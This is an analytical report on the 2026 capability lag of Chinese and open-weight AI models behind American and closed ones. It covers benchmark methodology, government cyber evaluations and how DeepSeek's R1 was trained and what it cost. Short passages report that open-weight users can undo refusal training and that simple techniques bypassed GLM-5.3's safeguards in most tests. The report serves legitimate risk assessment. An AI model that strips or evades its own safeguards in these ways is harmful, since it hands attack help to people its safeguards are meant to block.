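The most quoted figure for the gap in 2026 is Stanford HAI's 2.7%, from which its report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

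That division has no meaning, because zero on the Arena scale is arbitrary. Subtract 1,000 from every rating, and every prediction about who wins stays the same, but the gap becomes 8.4%. Add 1,000 and it is 1.6%. What the ratings do predict is how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

If ties are left out, voters can be expected to prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, which is a modest but real advantage. Arena percentages look small even when models differ greatly in capability. For example, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small model that was the best open-weight one on Arena in May 2023, by 174 points. This was a gap of 15.2% in Stanford HAI's units, and it corresponds to voters preferring GPT-4 in only 73% of comparisons.

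The votes also measure something narrower than capability. When two models both answer an everyday question well, voters choose by style or at random, even if one model is much better at hard problems. Stanford HAI warns about the platform, citing research by Singh and colleagues which argues that companies can test variants there privately and that extra Arena data improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the figures aren't comparable because the older ones are differences in benchmark scores and the new one is a ratio of Arena ratings.

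The boldest headline about Kimi K3 was also based on Arena results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a web page. In Arena's broader text ranking, Axios reported only that K3 was ahead of Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes another series of percentages. According to China Daily, the US lead over China fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts it at 6% in June. The series appears to use LiveBench, which ranks models by their average score on questions with checkable answers. Unlike Arena's scale, LiveBench's has a true zero,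 so a percentage gap is meaningful. But the gap shrinks as models approach the maximum score. Suppose the leader's odds of success are always twice the follower's. When the leader scores 70%, the follower scores 54%, a gap of 16 points. When the leader reaches 97%, the follower is at 94%, and the gap is 3 points. A fall like the one Bloomberg reported could therefore happen without the follower's odds improving relative to the leader's.

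Saturation may not be the whole explanation, because strong Chinese models were also released in those months. But the two series can't both be measuring the same gap. In early 2026, Bloomberg put it at 15% and Stanford put it at 2.7%, and China Daily reported both figures in the same article.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

Kimi K3 had independent scores on two broad indices within days of its release, and they implied very different lags. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (56) and Fable 5 (60). Those models were released 49 and 37 days before K3, so K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, with a central estimate of 1.5 months from the analyst scaling01. The same analyst's preliminary ECI estimate put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

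Much of the difference comes from what each benchmark tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had shifted its index towards agentic work in June. The largest weights were 20% for GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare models' work on office tasks, 16% for Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 14% for simulated customer service at a bank. Together with a test of scientific programming, these made up 58% of the index. No component tested mathematics specifically. K3 did well on the heavily weighted tests. Its GDPval-AA rating was 1,668, compared with 1,600 for Opus 4.8 and 1,190 for Moonshot's previous model.

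For the ECI estimate, scaling01 used results on science and factual questions, chess puzzles, a test of office work, a test of training other models, and two sets of mathematics problems. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, the harder of the two mathematics sets, where it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

The indexes also combine test results differently. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average with weights chosen by the company, so a point gained on an easy test can count as much as one gained on a hard test, whereas the ECI adjusts for difficulty. The ECI score that scaling01 predicted from K3's Artificial Analysis result was 2.8 points higher than the one calculated directly. That difference equals about 2.4 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, although it is within the margins of error. K3's mix of strengths and weaknesses suited the Artificial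 Analysis index better than the ECI, and that alone could explain most of the disagreement over its lag.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives two single-model estimates that show the same pattern for earlier models. It matches each open-weight model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index, a method that tends to understate the lag.

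| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on a different set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (preliminary ECI) |

Artificial Analysis tests models independently, yet its index puts V4 Pro about as close to the frontier as DeepSeek did, so the tester's independence cannot explain the difference between lags of two and eight months. The content of the tests matters more. The table also shows that the direction of the trend depends on the measure. From V4 Pro to GLM-5.2, the lag grew by more than a month on one measure and shrank by two months on the other.

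Revisions to the index can change the gap between the same two models. In April, on version 4.0, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and V4 Pro 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). On version 4.1 in June, they scored 55 and 44, so the gap grew from 8 points to 11 although neither model had changed. The revision replaced several tests with harder ones and dropped one that no longer separated the best models. Similarly, K3 was 3 points behind Fable 5 on version 4.1 but 6 points behind on Artificial Analysis' version 4.3, with 44 against 50, even though version 4.3 included a new test of business software on which K3 had ranked first in July. In both cases the Chinese model fell further behind on the harder index, as one would expect if saturated tests had understated the gap.

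By November the company was on version 5, and none of June's tests remained in its original form. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at a quarter each. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that score differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models, so his public gallery of models stores each version's scores separately (Raschka, 2026). A chart that joins scores from different versions would show both American and Chinese models getting worse.

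The current version also uses only American models as AI judges, which a Chinese developer could object to. These judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decide much of the result on AA-Briefcase, which carries 15% of the weight. Using models from three companies limits favoritism towards any one company's model, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all three might share.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

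CAISI's tests leave more room for higher scores than most, but CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and outsiders cannot check PortBench. These concerns cast only limited doubt on the eight-month result, because the gap was just as large on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which anyone can download. However, CAISI designed CTF-Archive-Diamond, ran V4 Pro on only part of it, and estimated the full score statistically.

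The weights are a more serious concern. CAISI's five domains count equally, so in the V4 Pro evaluation the only cybersecurity test and the only abstract reasoning test each counted for 20%, and PortBench for 10%. These three tests had the largest gaps and together made up half the weight, compared with a third if all nine benchmarks had counted equally. It is reasonable to give the three mathematics tests less than equal weight, since all three are saturated, but a different and equally defensible weighting would probably have given a shorter lag.

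The test set-up could also affect the comparison. CAISI limits how much text a model may process in each agentic task, which can hurt a model that needs many attempts. In its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it tested the American models with their outer safety filters switched off. This is the right choice for comparing what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't buy those versions. For a hacker with a normal account, the gap would be smaller than CAISI measured.

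Any single score also hides large differences between domains. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall in CAISI's tests, but in cybersecurity it was level with February's Opus 4.6, a lag of only four months. The spread was wider for Kimi K3, which led Arena's ranking for web-page coding in the same month that the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. The agencies gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run arbitrary code, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leaders reached step 28.5.

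Even within one domain, the gap depends on the length of the task. thezvi cites earlier results from the UK institute in which open-weight models were about four months behind on short hacking tasks but closer to seven on the network attack. thezvi also objects that Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks at maximum effort, with far more text per answer than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol typically use in similar tests. That objection is weaker for the Artificial Analysis result, where K3 cost $0.94 a task, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as Opus 4.8.

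### Recalculating the gap

Two analyses apply several measures to the same set of models. SPAR tracked 447 models up to March 2026 and calculated the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese model on three metrics. The gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, nearly a fivefold difference. These percentages have the same weaknesses as the others, but the US led on all three metrics.

The other analysis, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), measures in months how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On the main Artificial Analysis index, a straight line through the lag reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, then repeated the calculation for 18 measures from the same source and found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months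 to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. Dborin meant the title as a joke about the first result, and the date has now passed with the best Chinese open-weight models still behind the closed leaders. The comparison isn't quite one between countries, but it shows how an index that leans towards coding can make progress in one field look like a collapse of the whole lead.

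A few conclusions hold on every reasonable measure. American models were ahead overall throughout 2026 on the ECI, CAISI's scale, every version of the Artificial Analysis index and Stanford's Arena figures. Epoch AI finds the same for every year since 2023. The two countries traded the lead only on Arena, at times when a few points separated them and voters were split almost evenly. The Chinese lag in 2026 was well under a year on every broad index, and it was shorter than average in coding and office work.

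Both the direction of the trend and the exact number of months depend on which index is used. For a company choosing a model for everyday office work or programming, the relevant lag is probably one to three months. For hard mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles or long chains of difficult steps, the better-supported range is four to eight months, because the tests behind it are still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

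## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the lag between China and the United States. The two measurements still differ, partly because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and those count for China but not for the open-weight side. American companies also publish weights. Before 2025, Meta's Llama models almost always attracted the most attention among open-weight models, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, currently the best American open-weight model.

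Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, but that open-weight models trailed by only about three months over almost the same period. One reason for the difference is that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived that September. The two calculations also treat near-ties differently, so the real difference between the two lags is probably smaller than four months.

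### Why open release cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban abusers, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. Publishing the weights permanently ends most of that control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Copies can also circulate on private machines that nobody monitors. But open weights also let an organisation keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its own work, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or discontinue.

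For a dangerous capability, the open-weight lag is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic used that time by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April 2026, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of Anthropic's models. The authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI reported that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 let it help build attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

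The largest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer's memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A capability therefore reaches organisations with their own servers some months before it reaches individuals.

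People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system which stops one attack can protect millions of other targets. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, calls Delangue's argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Patching delays support that concern. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

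That month's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures also prompted Lambert (2026), a prominent advocate of open models, to reconsider their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert thought AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise with that wave, but that it had also brought more people into patching.

### From a year to four months

Epoch AI's 2024 study, which predates its capability index, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, the index showed a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and an average score gap of 7 points. The lag has varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the best closed model within weeks.

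In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the score gap at 8 points. Its 2025 estimate of the lag was three months, but the increase isn't good evidence of a widening gap, because four months is well within the range of the earlier estimate and the method had changed. The 2025 calculation averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the 2026 one averaged it over days, which gives more weight to long waits between open-weight releases.

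There is a puzzle in the May figures. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to

8/14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

and not four. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It repeatedly refits the index on resampled benchmark results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those refits. An open-weight model that is probably weaker can therefore pass as equal. When Epoch AI required it to have the higher central score, the average lag rose to six months.

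The frontier's pace explains the remaining month, as one day's scores illustrate. On 23 April 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points in the May version of the index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro that day, with 159.4. On the long-run trend, the gap of 7.8 points equals 6.6 months. But the closed frontier had passed 151.6 only on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was 5.2 months behind by date. The frontier rose about 9 points in that time, or more than 20 points a year, so each point represented less time than usual.

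The tie rule shortens the lag further. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, less than two points above K2.6. If the two count as tied, the lag runs from 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and falls to 4.4 months. If K2.6 also counts as tied with those two models, the lag falls to 2.6 months. The rule resolves every doubtful case in the follower's favour, so the six-month figure is the better central estimate for early 2026.

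The gap may be longer than six months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that leading companies do not always release their best models. On its test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, which uses photographs of three builds, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Release by release

Individual releases make it easier to see whether the lag has a trend. The table below matches each open-weight model to the first closed model that scored at least as high in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, an approach that tends to understate the lag. The last column uses the same approach on the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Those figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

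| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on the ECI | Lag on the Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1 months | 2.3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 months | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 months | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 months | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 months | – |
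| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 months | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | – | 2.1 months |

On the ECI, the lag grew during 2025 and has since varied between about five and seven months with no clear trend. The Progress Index gives shorter lags than the ECI for the two Kimi models. Its lag for DeepSeek-R1 is longer because it matches R1 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024. On the ECI, R1 scored above those models, so its lag is measured from the release of the full o1 that December.

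Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the recent open-weight models. When its weights became public on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, the figure EconoTimes quoted, only because a month had passed. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the Progress Index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Ergo was level with Claude Fable 5 from June, so Raschka calculates that it is almost six months behind the closed frontier and about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

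### The lag in cybersecurity

An open-weight lag has the clearest practical meaning in cybersecurity, where AISI's July study measured it in two ways. One used 70 short tasks, chosen from a set of 96 so that the results could be compared with older ones. Of the 70, 18 needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years of cybersecurity experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

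At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

The other measurement used simulated networks, which require a model to plan and carry out a long attack on its own. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The headline range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on both kinds of test.

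On the network, V4 Pro did worse than that range suggests. It fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4 Pro's lag behind the frontier on long attacks must have been more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

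Open-weight models were far cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length network run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 |
| Full-length network run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 |
| Short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| Short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 |

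One run with Opus costs about as much as 70 with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model gets stuck at the same point every time.

The study probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It also covers only cybersecurity. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI therefore warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

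### Did the narrowing last?

The first test of that warning came within weeks, when the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3. K3 was far behind the strongest American models, as described earlier, but it was a clear advance on GLM-5.2. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, it scored 32%, compared with 24%.

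UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. If attempts are independent and these rates are right, K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the closed models would need two or three. One success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of K3's success rate, but it shows that K3 could already sometimes complete an attack that the leading models completed in most attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route in, so the result applies to small, poorly defended systems.

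By the autumn, open-weight models had closed most of the gap. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK institute later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched June's Claude Mythos 5, which puts Kimi four to five months behind when its weights became public.

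Both results fall within the four-to-seven-month range from July, so the improvement on 2025 seems to have lasted, but the lag hasn't clearly shrunk further. The lag for GLM-5.3 is longer than the four months measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but it was measured on a different scale, so it isn't evidence that the gap reopened. The April jumps did not leave open-weight models permanently behind. Judging by the K3.1 Pro result, defenders had at most seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of weights with similar cyber capability.

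### Perpetual catch-up or convergence?

Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argued in February 2026 that open models were not closing in on the best closed ones. Every four to six months a new open-weight model causes excitement, but the lag then returns to about six months. He expected it to remain at six to nine months, and thought public benchmarks overstated how good open models are because developers can tune for them. He thought open models should find it easier to stay close in coding, because public code is plentiful and programs can be checked automatically. He was also surprised that the leaders' much larger resources had not widened their lead.

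Open-weight models also trailed closed ones before the current Chinese models appeared. SemiAnalysis compared models on the benchmarks of their own time, with the best score in each era set to 100. Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. OpenAI had already released GPT-4o that May, and DeepSeek V3 matched it in December, seven months later.

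Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) makes the case for convergence. It reported in September that the best open-weight model was only three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price, and five points behind on the ECI. From METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The closed leader can then handle tasks

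2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open model can. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months, or by the second half of 2027.

That forecast depends almost entirely on the closed models' doubling time. METR's own estimate for the frontier is 129 days, or 4.2 months. If closed models doubled at that rate instead of every 5.5 months, with the same lag and open-model rate, open models would take more than four years to catch up. Mozilla's five-point gap on the ECI had also grown to about 15 points by November.

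The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", which is close to what Lambert calls perpetual catch-up. They differ on what matters. Open models are cheaper for the growing number of tasks that both kinds of model can do, where the remaining gap is irrelevant, but users still need closed models for the hardest tasks. The evidence on the lag favors Lambert. The five open-weight models in the release-by-release table for November 2025 to July 2026 were an average of 5.8 months behind on the ECI, and the lag on one index, which had been extrapolated to reach zero in December 2026, did not disappear.

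### Are Chinese companies moving to closed models?

Alibaba now withholds the weights of some of its models. It published the weights of Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025 but offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026 only through its own service, according to the table published with Epoch AI's May estimate. So far this has done little to set back open-weight models. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, and 20 days later Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

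The other leading Chinese companies have not followed. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot now sells access to a model before publishing its weights, but the planned delay for Kimi K3 was at most 11 days, and the actual delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 days. If anything, Moonshot's terms have become more permissive. Epoch AI classes the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use and those of K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. The clearest retreat from open weights was by Meta, an American company whose Llama models once led the field. In April 2026, it offered Muse Spark only as a service.

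A policy change at one company could still alter the open-weight lag considerably. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 closed, the best open-weight model on 27 July 2026 would have been GLM-5.2. The open-weight lag on the ECI would then have been about eight months instead of 4.7, while China's lag behind the United States would have stayed the same.

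## How did DeepSeek and later followers catch up?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from late December, describes how the company had already used an internal R1 model to improve the reasoning of its ordinary chat model.

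R1 caught up only in some fields. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) compared it with the full o1 of December 2024, using OpenAI's published scores because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students, and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, well below o1's 47.0%. SemiAnalysis put R1 12 points behind on its own mix of reasoning tests, and found that DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

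### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few groups of parameters, called "experts", to process each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, V3 was the best open base model of its time and was trained with a tenth of the computation used for Meta's Llama 3, the next best.

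Several of the techniques behind V3 were DeepSeek's own. One saves memory by compressing the information that the model stores about earlier text. Another solves the common problem of routers overloading a few experts. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number that affects only the routing, and lowered it slightly after any training step that overloaded that expert. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which it says nobody had shown to work on such a large model.

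The next stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards. DeepSeek gave V3 problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with one correct result and coding tasks with automatic tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right and it followed the required format. DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

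A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and A sets how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. GRPO doesn't need the second network of similar size that PPO, the standard method, uses to evaluate attempts.

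If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a base model that already solves some of the problems, which is why V3 mattered. Over 10,400 training steps, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek showed the model no worked solutions at this stage, but its answers grew longer and it began to check and revise its work.

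This version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3 on the whole set. A final, shorter round of reinforcement learning also rewarded general helpfulness. These steps lifted the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of everyday answers, from 24.7% to 87.6%. They raised the AIME score by only two points over R1-Zero, because the reasoning ability came mainly from the trial and error used to train R1-Zero.

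OpenAI had shown with o1 that such a reasoning model was possible but had not published a recipe, so DeepSeek worked one out with its own algorithm. It had some indirect help from OpenAI, because the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The widely quoted cost of R1, $5.576 million, is the cost of the final training of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported that this training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips, because it counts only chip-hours. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, not counting trials on a smaller model. Together, the final runs for both models cost about $5.9 million.

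The figure is plausible for what it covers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicts 2.5 million chip-hours from known scaling laws, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

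The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of other companies' final runs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, cites estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. By those estimates, V3 was 14 to 30 times cheaper, although GPT-4 was almost two years older. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American company's whole research budget is misleading, because it covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek resembled them, its total spending on research computation was more than twice the cost of its final runs.

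Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models took little computation to train. The table gives its estimates in units of 10²⁴ operations, with its confidence labels.

| Model | Release | Training computation | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
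| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much computation as R1 and scored about the same. Kimi K2 Thinking took a fifth as much computation as GPT-4 and scored 19 points higher. It took nearly the same computation as R1 and scored about 6 points higher, so its gain over R1 must have come mostly from better methods and data. Developers outside China have also used small runs. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took 4.9 units and scored 139.6. The ratios for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max could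 be far off, because the estimates of their computation are speculative.

### What happened after R1

The American companies soon pulled away from DeepSeek. OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored slightly higher than R1, 11 days after R1 came out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.0 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached 146.8 in April. DeepSeek's May update of R1 scored 141.8, and V3.2, in December, scored 144.6. DeepSeek's lag behind the first American model to score at least as high grew from about one month in January to two in May and seven and a half in December. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 15 months after R1. Just before V4 came out, DeepSeek's best model scored about the same as American models from a year earlier.

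China as a whole was not that far behind, because other companies had overtaken DeepSeek:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | 235 billion |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | about 1 trillion |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | about 1 trillion |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion |
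| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion |
| September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion |

Z.ai had also released GLM-5.3 by August. Several companies have therefore taken turns holding China's lag steady at roughly half a year. DeepSeek is still competing. Its V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak hours, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that an October update brought the model closer to the frontier. Later that month, the names of three V5 models appeared in DeepSeek's public code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026).

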